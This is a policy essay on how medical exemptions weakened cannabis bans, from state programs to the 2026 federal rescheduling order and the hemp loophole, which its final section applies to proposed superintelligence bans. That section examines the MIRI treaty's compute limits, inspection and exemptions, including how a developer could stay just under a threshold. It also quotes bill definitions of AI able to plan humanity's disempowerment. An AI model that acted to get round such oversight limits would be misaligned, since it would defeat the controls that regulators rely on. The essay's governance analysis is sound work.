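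Texas began with a much narrower law in 2015, which let specialists prescribe cannabis with no more than 0.5 percent THC to people whose epilepsy had not responded to other drugs. Epilepsy was becoming more prominent in the case for medical cannabis at the time. The Monkey Cage reports Hannah's count of articles in *The Washington Post* that paired medical marijuana with particular illnesses. From 1995 to 1999, 73 mentioned HIV or AIDS, and only seven mentioned epilepsy, opioid addiction or post-traumatic stress. In the five years to 2017, 31 mentioned HIV or AIDS, while 83 mentioned epilepsy, 71 opioid addiction and 41 post-traumatic stress. Conservative legislators may have found it easier to help patients with these conditions than patients with HIV or AIDS.

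Texas has steadily widened its exemption. Legislators added other neurological diseases, terminal cancer and autism in 2019, then all cancers and post-traumatic stress in 2021, when they also raised the THC limit to 1 percent. In 2025 they added chronic pain, replaced the percentage limit with a limit on each dose, and raised the number of licensed suppliers from three to as many as 15. Most patients on Colorado's register qualified through chronic pain, so the list of qualifying conditions alone no longer keeps the Texas program small.

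But Texas legislators still decide who may supply cannabis, and Texans can't propose laws themselves. Hawaii also has no citizen initiative and still bans adult use, though its voters are far more liberal than Texas voters.

The larger loophole in the Texas ban was for hemp, not medicine. After Congress legalized hemp in 2018, Texas passed its own hemp law, and thousands of shops began selling intoxicating products made with THC from hemp. Adults with no medical complaint could buy these products, while patients in the official program had to find a registered doctor. An exemption for farmers can greatly weaken a ban even when the medical exemption is strict.

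Montana tried to narrow its medical exemption in 2011, after a boom in patient numbers, but still legalized adult use nine years later. Traveling clinics had helped raise its register to about 30,000 patients by 2011, in a state of a million people. The legislature voted to repeal the medical law, and when the governor vetoed the repeal, it passed strict limits instead. Patient numbers fell sharply, even though courts suspended some of the limits, including a cap of three patients per supplier. Voters loosened the law in 2016 and approved adult use in 2020 with 57 percent of the vote. The limits may have slowed the industry's growth in the meantime.

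### Medicinal alcohol, opioids and cocaine

The Volstead Act of 1919, which put Prohibition into effect, included a medical exemption that let doctors prescribe alcohol. According to Bruggebrew's *Harnessing Medical Discord to Influence Marijuana Policy*, this was the only exception that allowed anyone to distribute hard liquor. Doctors had to use special prescription pads from the Treasury, but they and their patients still abused the exemption widely. Some doctors prescribed more alcohol than they had before the ban, probably for the money.

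Congress tightened the exemption within two years. In early 1921 the attorney general decided that doctors could prescribe beer, and brewers prepared to sell it as medicine. The Willis-Campbell Act, passed that November, banned beer prescriptions. It also limited each doctor to 100 prescriptions in 90 days and each patient to half a pint of pure alcohol every ten days, about the amount in a pint of strong whiskey.

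Many doctors objected. The American Medical Association had discouraged medicinal alcohol in 1917, but when its journal surveyed 53,900 physicians a month after the new act, 51 percent of the 31,115 who replied called whiskey a necessary treatment. Thousands of doctors also resented having to act as saloonkeepers for their communities. In 1922 the association asked Congress for relief from the limits. Samuel Lambert, a New York physician, challenged them in court and lost at the Supreme Court in 1926. The Court ruled that Congress could restrict prescriptions, partly because doctors disagreed about alcohol's medical value.

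Prohibition ended in 1933, but the exemption was probably a minor cause. Doctors told the journal that moonshine was available in practically every community, so people who wanted a drink didn't need a prescription. The Depression also gave governments a strong reason to tax alcohol again. The episode shows that legislators can tighten an abused exemption and keep it tight for years, even when organized doctors object, but that policing the exemption well can't save a ban that millions of people are already ignoring.

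Cannabis once had a medical exemption that gradually weakened. Bruggebrew explains that the federal tax law of 1937 allowed medical use but made users register and pay a dollar an ounce. Later rules against diversion to non-medical use further discouraged doctors and researchers. In 1942 cannabis was removed from the *United States Pharmacopoeia*, the country's standard reference on medicines. The American Medical Association had opposed the 1937 law, but no large group of patients or sellers defended the exemption.

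Opioids and cocaine are stronger evidence that medical use and a ban can coexist. The federal government restricted both in 1914 but left them available to doctors, and no US state now lets adults buy either for recreational use. Surgeons still use cocaine to numb the nose and throat, and hospitals rely on morphine. Both drugs are in Schedule II, the strictest class that doctors can prescribe.

The opioid exemption widened on a far larger scale than Colorado's cannabis exemption, and it had an extremely rich industry behind it. Manufacturers promoted the drugs for ordinary chronic pain, and some clinics sold prescriptions to almost anyone. In 2012, American pharmacies filled more than 255 million opioid prescriptions, about four for every five people. The public and legislators responded by demanding tighter controls.

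Opioids kill many people by overdose, which cannabis rarely if ever does. Opioid makers also profited without adult-use legalization, because doctors prescribed their drugs and insurers paid for them. Hardly any voters wanted shops to sell heroin. A medical exemption seems to need a popular, or at least tolerated, nonmedical use before it can lead to legalization. Oregon went furthest toward tolerance in 2020, when voters removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug. Legislators restored criminal penalties in 2024, after complaints about public drug use and a rise in overdose deaths.

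### Medical cannabis in other countries

Britain kept control of its exemption by limiting who could prescribe. The government changed the law to allow prescriptions in November 2018, after publicity about two boys with severe epilepsy. According to *Cannabis for Medical Use* (Baratta, Pignata and colleagues, 2022), family doctors can't prescribe medical cannabis. A hospital specialist has to prescribe it, generally for severe epilepsy, nausea from chemotherapy or muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis, after other treatments have failed.

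Even this system has widened, as private clinics hired qualified specialists and prescribed cannabis to tens of thousands of people, many of them for pain or anxiety. As in Colorado, a few willing doctors were enough to widen access. But patients get the drug from pharmacies, there are no cannabis shops, and neither Conservative nor Labour governments have moved to legalize non-medical use.

Israel's pharmacy system has remained medical on a larger scale. Baratta and colleagues report that by February 2022, about 100,000 people, roughly 1 percent of the population, had permission to use medical cannabis. That share is among the highest outside North America, though Oklahoma's was about nine times as large. Recreational sale was still illegal in Israel, and doctors could prescribe cannabis for conditions outside the official list only when other treatments had failed.

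Canada's exemption was much looser, and legalization followed. An Ontario court ruled in 2000 that the ban was unconstitutional unless sick people could get cannabis, and the government set up a medical program the next year. Baratta and colleagues report that patients can use cannabis for any symptom without trying other treatments first. Patients can buy it from a licensed seller, grow it or name someone to grow it for them. Commercial medical producers were already operating when Canada opened its adult-use market in October 2018, and they became major suppliers.

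Canada's path resembles Colorado's, but the decision was more centralized. Justin Trudeau's Liberal Party promised legalization before winning the 2015 election, arguing that it would keep cannabis away from children and profits away from criminals. The medical cannabis industry made the promise easier to carry out. It is unclear whether the Liberals would have made it without that industry, because legalization was already popular and some American states had already legalized cannabis.

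Germany legalized after only seven years of broad medical access, although its medical system was stricter than Canada's. From 2017 doctors could prescribe cannabis on a special narcotics form when standard treatment was unavailable or unsuitable, and patients got it from pharmacies. In 2021 a new three-party coalition agreed to legalize, and the law took effect in April 2024. It lets adults possess 25 grams in public, grow three plants and join nonprofit growing clubs, but it doesn't let ordinary shops sell cannabis.

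The same law took cannabis off the narcotics list, so doctors no longer need the special form to prescribe it. Online clinics and pharmacies became the easiest way to buy legally, and imports of medical cannabis more than doubled in 2024. German legalization thus loosened the medical exemption, the reverse of the wedge claim. In 2025 the government proposed requiring an in-person doctor's visit and banning pharmacies from mailing cannabis.

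Thailand has gone furthest both in loosening its cannabis rules and in tightening them again. It legalized medical cannabis in 2019, and in June 2022 the health ministry removed the plant from its list of narcotics. Officials said they wanted to encourage medical use and help farmers. But parliament had not passed a law to regulate sales, and thousands of shops opened for tourists and local users. In June 2025 the ministry again required buyers of cannabis flower to have a medical prescription.

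A minister's order was enough to reverse legalization in Thailand because legalization had also rested on a ministerial order. The cannabis shops had lost their main protector a week earlier, when the party that had championed cannabis left the governing coalition. They had become a large industry in three years, but no statute or popular vote protected them, which suggests that policy feedback requires more than a large number of businesses.

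A few countries relaxed their cannabis laws without first exempting medical use. The Netherlands began tolerating small cannabis sales in the 1970s, decades before its pharmacies offered medical cannabis in 2003. Uruguay became the first country to legalize adult use in 2013, without a working medical program. President José Mujica wanted to take the trade away from criminals, and polls found that most Uruguayans opposed the law. No US state has legalized this way. Uruguay's example shows that a country can legalize without a medical exemption first, but not whether American voters would have done so.

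### The 2026 votes in Massachusetts and Idaho

Massachusetts held the first statewide vote on whether to close an established adult-use market. Question 8, on the ballot in November 2026, would have ended recreational sales and home growing but kept the medical program and still let adults possess up to an ounce. Even the opponents of legalization proposed returning to a mostly medical market rather than a full ban.

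Voters rejected the measure by 1,964,006 to 632,881, or 75.6 percent to 24.4. The campaigns for and against it spent nearly $6.5 million in total, according to *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026). The political arm of Smart Approaches to Marijuana, the national group that Kevin Sabet leads, ran the repeal campaign and provided most of its money. Many opponents of repeal argued that closing the shops would revive the illegal market.

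In 2016, 46 percent of Massachusetts voters opposed legalization, but ten years later only about half that share wanted to reverse it. A shift in national opinion can't explain the change, because support in Gallup's polls was just four points higher in 2025 than in 2016. Some former opponents may have found the shops harmless or come to value the taxes and jobs. Others may still dislike legalization but see no point in sending buyers back to dealers.

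Caution probably explains part of the difference. Undecided people often vote no on ballot questions, which meant keeping the ban in 2016 and keeping the shops in 2026. An August poll had found 33 percent for repeal and 55 percent against, so most of the undecided seem to have voted no. The order of reforms therefore matters, because if an exemption helps legalization win one close vote, the result may last even where support was barely a majority.

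Idaho's vote was about who could change the law in future. The state has no medical exemption, and its Republican legislature wanted to stop voters from creating one. The proposed amendment would have reserved to legislators the "power and authority to legalize" marijuana and other psychoactive substances (Armentano, 2026, *Idaho's HJR 4 Isn't Anti-Marijuana, It's Anti-Democracy*). It needed only a simple majority to pass (News From The States).

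With 36 of the 44 counties reporting, more than 66 percent of voters had opposed the amendment, according to *Proposal granting Idaho Legislature full control over drug legalization fails* (Ratliff, 2026). On the same day, Idahoans defeated an initiative to loosen the state's abortion laws, so many of them evidently valued the power to propose laws more than they wanted liberal ones. The result therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of them want legal cannabis.

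*Idaho Voters Defeat Constitutional Amendment That Would Have Prohibited Using the Initiative* (Winger, 2026) appeared alongside reports that Utah voters had refused to make some initiatives harder to pass and that Missouri voters had stopped their legislature from repealing laws made by initiative. Armentano works for NORML and had an obvious interest in calling Idaho's amendment an attack on democracy, but the results in these other conservative states support that description.

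Idaho's ban remains in place for now because campaigners couldn't get a medical measure onto the ballot. An initiative needs valid signatures from at least 6 percent of registered voters in 18 legislative districts. The Idaho Secretary of State's Office found that the proposed Idaho Medical Cannabis Act had too few signatures overall and qualified in too few districts.

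## Federal law from approved drugs to the 2026 rescheduling order

The federal ban on cannabis stayed in place while states changed their own laws, but federal officials accommodated medical use in two ways. They approved a few cannabis-based drugs, which pharmacies sold like other medicines, and they gradually stopped enforcing the ban against state medical programs. The approved drugs had little effect on the ban, while non-enforcement allowed a national industry to grow.

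### The patient program and approved drugs

The federal government supplied marijuana to patients long before California's vote. The first recipient was Robert Randall, the glaucoma patient acquitted in 1976. After he sued to keep his supply, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up a program for others in 1978. Doctors applied separately for each patient. The University of Mississippi grew the plants under a government contract, and patients received tins of ready-rolled cigarettes.

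The paperwork kept the program tiny until the AIDS epidemic. Around 1990 Randall's organization began giving people with AIDS ready-made application packets, and applications multiplied. In 1991 James Mason, the head of the Public Health Service, announced that the program would end. He worried that if the government handed out marijuana, people would conclude that the drug couldn't be so bad. His worry matches Volokh's theory that people treat the law as evidence about a drug, so officials closed the exemption partly because they believed a version of the wedge claim. The program stopped taking new patients in March 1992, but the dozen or so people already in it kept receiving marijuana.

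Officials could point the rejected applicants to Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC. The FDA approved it for nausea from chemotherapy in 1985 and for weight loss in people with AIDS in December 1992. Marinol never had much of a recreational market. It works slowly, and many people dislike how it feels. In 1999 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) moved it from Schedule II to Schedule III after finding little sign of abuse.

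In June 2018, the FDA approved Epidiolex for two rare and severe forms of epilepsy. The drug is purified CBD, a non-intoxicating compound from the cannabis plant. The DEA put Epidiolex in Schedule V that September and removed it from the schedules in 2020.

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses too, so the list of approved conditions did not keep the use of these drugs narrow. The form of the products did. Each came in fixed doses from a manufacturer and a pharmacy, so no growers or dispensaries had an interest in selling to everyone. The manufacturers could even gain from the ban. In 2016 Insys, which had just won approval for a liquid form of THC, gave $500,000 to the campaign against adult-use legalization in Arizona. The legalization measure lost with 49 percent of the vote.

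But Marinol did not satisfy the demand for marijuana either. Patients who were vomiting had trouble keeping a capsule down, and Californians voted for their medical exemption 11 years after the drug's approval. After that, people who wanted marijuana instead of Marinol could increasingly get it under state law. The approved drugs are therefore weak evidence that a pharmacy system alone could have contained medical cannabis.

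### The Justice Department memos and the spending bar

The 2009 Ogden memo, which sped up Colorado's boom, was only advice to prosecutors. It gave sellers no defense in court, and the Justice Department could withdraw it at any time. In June 2011, Deputy Attorney General James Cole wrote that the memo was never meant to protect large commercial growers and sellers. Federal agents raided Richard Lee's cannabis school in Oakland in April 2012.

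Cole issued a more lenient memo in August 2013, after Colorado and Washington had legalized adult use. It listed eight federal priorities, such as keeping marijuana away from children, criminal gangs and states that still banned it. The department would mostly leave the trade alone in states that regulated it strictly, whether or not the customers were patients.

These dates only partly support Kilmer and MacCoun's argument that medical programs showed states what the federal government would tolerate. Colorado's licensed medical shops had mostly survived by 2012, which must have been encouraging. But voters there and in Washington approved adult use less than a year and a half after Cole's warning, without knowing how the department would respond. Later states got a clearer signal from the federal response to adult-use laws rather than to medical programs.

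Congress gave medical sellers firmer protection. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 273 to 152 against a proposal to stop the Justice Department from spending money against state medical programs. In May 2014 it approved a similar proposal by 219 to 189, and the spending ban became law that December. Republicans controlled the House both times, and public support for medical marijuana had hardly changed, but the number of states with exemptions had grown from eight to more than 20. This fits Trachtman's argument that a state's reform puts pressure on its members of Congress, and it is some of the better evidence that the spread of exemptions helped protect them.

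The department argued that the bar stopped it from suing states but not from prosecuting sellers. A federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), but protected only people who had strictly followed state law. In 2022, another appeals court was more lenient about small violations.

In 2019 the House voted 267 to 165 to protect adult-use programs as well, but the Senate did not agree. Adult-use sellers had already lost the 2013 memo, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew in January 2018. No wave of prosecutions followed, and 16 more states legalized adult use. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent administrations have not made a priority of prosecuting medical or adult-use sellers where state law permits the sales.

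### The April 2026 order

In May 2024, the Justice Department proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III, but the hearing it planned never took place. On April 23, 2026, days after President Trump complained that officials were "slow-walking" the change, the department announced a narrower order that took effect without a hearing.

The Drug Enforcement Administration's order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), moved two groups of products to Schedule III: FDA-approved drugs that contain marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical license. The first group seems to be for future products, since the order leaves Marinol and other previously rescheduled drugs where they were. The second already had millions of customers. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including everything grown for adult-use shops.

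The same flower can therefore be in either schedule, depending on the seller's license. Reason magazine says this is hard to reconcile with the statute, whose criteria concern a drug's risks and medical value rather than who sells it.

The order's unusual split between medical and recreational marijuana comes from its legal basis. Normally the attorney general must weigh eight factors and go through a formal rulemaking to move a drug to another schedule. But for drugs that the United States must control under certain treaties, the Controlled Substances Act lets the attorney general choose the schedule that best carries out the treaty, without the usual findings and procedures. Cannabis falls under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that requires governments to limit it to medical and scientific purposes. So Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche could use the treaty to reschedule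 medical marijuana, but it would have been a poor justification for loosening control of recreational marijuana.

The treaty also requires a government agency to buy the whole crop. Under the order, the DEA buys each registered grower's harvest at a nominal price set by the grower, then immediately sells it back for the same price plus a fee.

Blanche chose Schedule III partly because the Department of Health and Human Services had recommended it in August 2023. The department could hardly have made that recommendation without the state exemptions. The DEA had long held that a drug has an accepted medical use only if, among other things, adequate controlled studies prove that it works. The department instead asked whether licensed practitioners in state programs had widespread experience with marijuana's medical use, and whether some credible scientific evidence supported at least one such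 use. It counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend marijuana to over six million patients. The exemptions therefore helped to change federal law, though only on marijuana as a medicine.

State-licensed businesses still have to register with the DEA to comply with the Controlled Substances Act. The order made this fairly easy:

- A state license is conclusive proof that the business is authorized under state law.
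- The DEA must register an applicant unless doing so would conflict with the public interest or the treaty.
- Businesses that applied within 60 days could keep operating while they waited.
- State rules on security, disposal and most labeling replace the federal ones.

Patients don't need a prescription if they have a signed and dated state certification that identifies them and the practitioner. Federal law now accepts each state's definition of a patient, however loose, so an Oklahoman whose doctor signed a form without naming an illness qualifies just as someone with cancer does.

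The largest immediate benefit is a lower tax bill. Section 280E of the tax code denies ordinary business deductions to anyone trafficking in a Schedule I or II drug. Suppose a shop sells $1 million worth of cannabis that cost it $600,000, and spends another $300,000 on rent and wages. Its real profit is $100,000. Under Section 280E it can subtract the cost of the cannabis but not the rent and wages, so it pays tax on $400,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it owes $84,000 instead of $21,000. The order freed medical licensees from this rule but not adult-use sellers, so a medical license has become much more valuable.

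It did not make the medical trade fully legal, however. Marijuana is still an unapproved drug, and the Congressional Research Service points out that selling an unapproved drug across state lines violates a separate federal law.

### Lawsuits over the order

The first challengers thought the order went too far. In May, MMJ (2026), a group of companies trying to develop cannabis drugs through the FDA process, petitioned a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. In September the court refused a request from a drug-testing trade association and a pharmaceutical company to suspend the order during the litigation (Angell, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, 2026). Like Insys in Arizona, companies that profit from the pharmaceutical route or from drug testing have reason to resist looser rules. The challenge continues, and in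 a November brief the opponents called the order an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*, 2026).

In October, the DEA registered hundreds of medical cannabis businesses but also issued new guidance. Three companies then sued because they thought the agency was making registration too hard (Angell, 2026, *Medical Marijuana Companies Sue DEA In Federal Court*). The DEA maintained that its guidance had "changed nothing," which the companies disputed in briefs (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*). Three Republican-led states supported the companies, arguing that the restrictions would harm their medical programs and patients (Angell, 2026, *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*). This defense of a cannabis industry by conservative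 state governments is much what policy feedback would predict.

On November 25 the court temporarily blocked the restrictions, according to *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (Angell, 2026). The ruling suspended a November 29 deadline for businesses that had applied on time. In *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know*, the cannabis lawyer Gilmore (2026) warns that the DEA can still order applicants to show why it should not reject them. Gilmore also warns of gaps in California's patient documentation, because the federal order requires a signed document but Proposition 215 accepted oral recommendations.

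### The hearing on wider rescheduling

The April order also set up a new hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III. The hearing began in the summer, with DEA administrative law judge Derek Julius presiding, and the agency admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. The government argued for the change. Its 50-page closing brief attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026).

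On September 29 Julius suspended the case to consider a report by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, on gaps in the government's written procedures for scheduling drugs. The report made no finding about cannabis (Hasse's *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026)). Julius admitted it as evidence but declined to hear more witnesses because the record already had over 2,500 pages of testimony (NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026)). The last briefs were due on November 5, and by early December the judge had not issued a recommendation.

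The DEA would not have to follow its judge's recommendation. In 1988 another of the agency's judges, Francis Young, recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II in a case that began with a NORML petition in 1972. The DEA's administrator rejected it the next year. This time the agency supports rescheduling, so it would probably accept a favorable recommendation. Adult-use shops could then deduct their expenses, but selling recreational marijuana would still be a federal crime, and the mandatory minimum sentences tied to quantities of marijuana would remain.

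### The hemp exemption

Congress made a third exemption in 2018, for farmers. It removed hemp from the legal definition of marijuana and defined hemp as cannabis whose dry weight is no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating form of THC. The limit looked strict because half a gram of dried hemp flower could contain at most 1.5 milligrams of delta-9 THC, too little to make most people high.

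But Congress had limited the concentration of one compound, not the amount of intoxicant in a product, and sellers found three ways to sell intoxicating products that met the law's wording. The simplest was to make the product heavier: at the 0.3 percent limit, a four-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC, more than the 5 or 10 milligrams in a typical cannabis edible.

Manufacturers also converted CBD from hemp into delta-8 THC, an intoxicating compound similar to delta-9 THC. The 2018 definition of hemp covered all of the plant's "derivatives" and "isomers" (compounds with the same atoms in a different arrangement) but capped only delta-9. In 2022 a federal appeals court agreed that the definition covered delta-8 made from hemp and said that any mistake was for Congress to fix.

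Others sold flower rich in THCA, an acid that turns into THC when heated. Flower with 0.2 percent delta-9 THC and 20 percent THCA passes the test. Heated THCA yields about 88 percent of its weight in THC, so that flower has the equivalent of nearly 18 percent THC when smoked.

Colorado's exemption had widened because severe pain is hard to verify, but laboratories can measure delta-9 THC precisely, and the hemp exemption widened anyway.

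Congress moved to close the gap in November 2025, in the package that ended a government shutdown. The 0.3 percent cap now applies to total THC, including THCA, and a finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container (Reed, 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). A single 5-milligram gummy contains about 13 times that amount. An industry group says the limits would eliminate 95 percent of hemp-derived cannabinoid products.

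Most of these limits were to take effect on November 12, 2026, but a law that Trump signed on September 2 postponed them to December 11, the day government funding runs out (Hasse 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). The ban on cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce naturally still took effect on November 12. A bill introduced in November would raise the cap to 1 percent and regulate the products instead. Fourteen Republican senators have urged Trump to oppose any further delay.

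So far, a large industry has won only a one-month delay. But closing the exemption in federal law may not end the trade. Minnesota's cannabis regulator says state law will still allow certain low-dose hemp products, and in July its director expected them to stay on sale at fewer shops. If federal agents leave those shops alone, hemp products will be in much the same position as adult-use marijuana.

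### Thirty years of exemptions under a federal ban

| Product | Federal status, early December 2026 | Lawful federal route to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Marinol | Schedule III | Prescription and pharmacy |
| Epidiolex | Not a controlled substance | Prescription and pharmacy |
| State-licensed medical cannabis | Schedule III | State certification and a DEA-registered seller |
| Adult-use cannabis | Schedule I | None |
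| Hemp gummy with 5 mg of delta-9 THC | Hemp, if within 0.3 percent, until December 11 | No federal license or prescription |

Congress has never repealed the 1970 marijuana ban, and every adult-use shop in the country still violates it. California's exemption has nevertheless lasted 30 years. So far, exemptions have greatly weakened federal enforcement but have not brought federal legalization, which differs from the usual wedge claim.

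They weren't the only reason enforcement declined. Federal marijuana trafficking sentences have fallen by roughly 90 percent since 2016, partly because legal American supply grew and cut into smuggling from Mexico. Each state that exempted patients, and later all adults, also stopped using its police to enforce part of the ban. A national government that enforced a ban with its own inspectors would not lose enforcers this way.

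## Medical exemptions in proposed AI bans and how far the cannabis case applies

The most detailed proposal for banning superintelligence is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The treaty would rely on international inspectors rather than local police. It would limit the size of the models anyone may train, but would let an international body exempt medical technology.

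### The treaty draft

The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a revised version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025).

Both versions limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

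Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) without permission. That much computation takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report the plan in advance and accept monitoring. Both versions ban anything larger. Leading developers had already passed that upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's researchers describe all these numbers as guesses.

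The medical exemption is in Article IV of the online draft, which would let the treaty's agency authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exemption could permit supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or make approval the default for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Each exemption would need a two-thirds vote of the 15-member executive council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

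The revised version changed the rules on who decides.

| | Online draft | Revised draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries | The United States and China at first |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report it; silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Medical exemption | Two-thirds vote of the council | The technical body grants it, unless either country vetoes it |
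| Changing the FLOP limits | Majority of council members who vote | The technical body proposes, and either country can veto |
| Medical research | No special mention | Permitted if it does not advance general capabilities |

The revision made medical exemptions easier to grant in one respect. Under the online draft, an exemption fails unless ten governments vote for it, while under the revised draft it takes effect unless the United States or China objects. But the revision made ordinary approval much harder, because a late reply no longer counts as approval. The revised draft also protects medical research more explicitly. The online *Article VIII* restricts any research that would make leading AI models more capable or efficient and does not mention medicine. Under the revised article, work on medical diagnosis and drug discovery is "permitted and encouraged," as long as it does not advance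 general cognitive capabilities.

Neither version defines medical technology. MIRI's *Summary* says the exempt training is for "narrow safety or medical purposes," but the clause itself does not include the word "narrow."

Both versions assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a developer could not safely train a model first and plead a medical purpose later. That assumption would leave little room for the kind of necessity defense that won Robert Randall his acquittal.

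### Bills in the United States and Britain

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation went into it. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison.

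The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors' summary contains no medical exemption. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible "medical breakthroughs." The sponsors apparently expect medical work to continue without an exemption because it falls outside the ban, which is plausible for most current uses of AI in medicine. But a drug company that needed a new advanced model would have to wait for the department's rules, and if the pause were long, such companies would have good reason to ask for an exemption.

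In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Andy Burnham to back a superintelligence ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill is also unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). None of these bans is in force, so a comparison has to use 30 years of experience with cannabis on one side and only the wording of proposals on the other.

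### A biology model just over the limit

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, shows how the treaty's exemption might work. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version, 7 percent more than either draft would allow. People could keep using ESM3 because it already exists. Suppose a company wanted to train a similar model from scratch after the treaty took effect, to design new drugs.

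Under the online draft, the director-general would have to consider the project safe, and ten of the 15 council members would have to vote for it. Under the revised draft, the technical body could authorize the project, and either the United States or China could veto the decision. The inspectors would presumably have to approve it too, because that rule covers all training above 10²² FLOP. The company would also have to show the technical body all its training code and data and use only techniques from an approved list.

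The company could avoid most of this by cutting the training by 6.5 percent. The model would then fall within the limit and probably work nearly as well. Under the online draft, the company would then only have to report its plan and wait 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. It could also start from the existing ESM3 and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about 9 percent of the original amount.

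Instead of granting a medical exemption, the council could raise the FLOP limit for all developers. Under the online draft, ten members are enough for a meeting, and a simple majority of those voting can change the limit once the director-general proposes it. Six votes could therefore be enough, while a medical exemption for one developer takes ten. The revised draft removes this anomaly by making both decisions subject to the same vetoes.

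A medical exemption would most help developers who want to train far above the limit, for example at 10²⁵ FLOP, since those just over it would have little need for one. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and only about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. To make much difference, a medical exemption would have to allow training on the scale of general-purpose models that were near the frontier a few years ago.

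The American bill would treat the protein model differently. A model that only designs proteins would not count as superintelligence under that part of the definition, because it does not match humans across a broad range of tasks. But Casar also pointed to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the capacity to help design biological weapons. A model that can design a useful protein might also be able to design a harmful one, in which case the ban would apply despite the model's medical purpose.

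### Seven differences between the cases

The cannabis exemptions widened and their industry became influential for several reasons, only some of which would apply to AI. The table covers seven features. The last column gives an estimate of whether an exemption would be more or less likely to undermine an AI ban than a cannabis ban, or would do more or less damage if it did.

| Feature | Cannabis | AI under the treaty draft | Danger to the AI ban |
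|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt and banned product | The same flower | Different for narrow models, the same for general ones | Lower for narrow models only |
| Who certifies medical purpose | At least 35,000 clinicians | One international body | Lower |
| Who can widen the exemption | Voters, legislators, officials, judges and doctors | The same body, subject to votes or vetoes | Lower |
| Paying industry | Grew up inside the exemption | Large before any ban begins | Higher |
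| Local defiance | States dropped their own bans | A country would have to leave or cheat | Lower while training needs many chips |
| Visible harm | Gradual and mostly mild | Possibly sudden | Higher |
| Reversal | Possible, though hard | Perhaps impossible | Much higher |

### Narrow and general medical models

Medical and recreational users of cannabis want the same plant, so anyone who can supply patients can supply everyone. Marinol and Epidiolex are prescription drugs sold in fixed doses by pharmacies, so they created no shops or growers with an interest in wider sales. An AI protein model is more like Marinol, because it cannot write software, hold a conversation or plan a takeover. A company that sold access to it would not be selling superintelligence.

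But a developer might propose a model that reads patients' records, searches the medical literature, suggests experiments and interprets the results. The same model could do many other kinds of intellectual work, possibly including AI research, which would make it much more like cannabis flower. The developer could also reasonably call it medical technology, because medicine involves a great deal of general reasoning.

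Inspectors could tell a protein model from a general-purpose one more reliably than a Colorado doctor could tell severe pain from faked pain. The revised draft entitles inspectors to see the training data, and protein sequences look nothing like text from the internet. A model for hospital doctors would be harder to classify, because it would have to be trained on ordinary language as well as medical records.

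The revised draft permits research on medical applications if the work does not advance general capabilities, which is a better test than medical purpose. Its exemption for large-scale training includes medical technology without that condition. Adding the condition there would exclude most models that resemble cannabis flower. The American bill goes further by banning systems that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance. The 2018 hemp law had no comparable safeguard, so manufacturers could turn legal CBD into intoxicating delta-8 THC.

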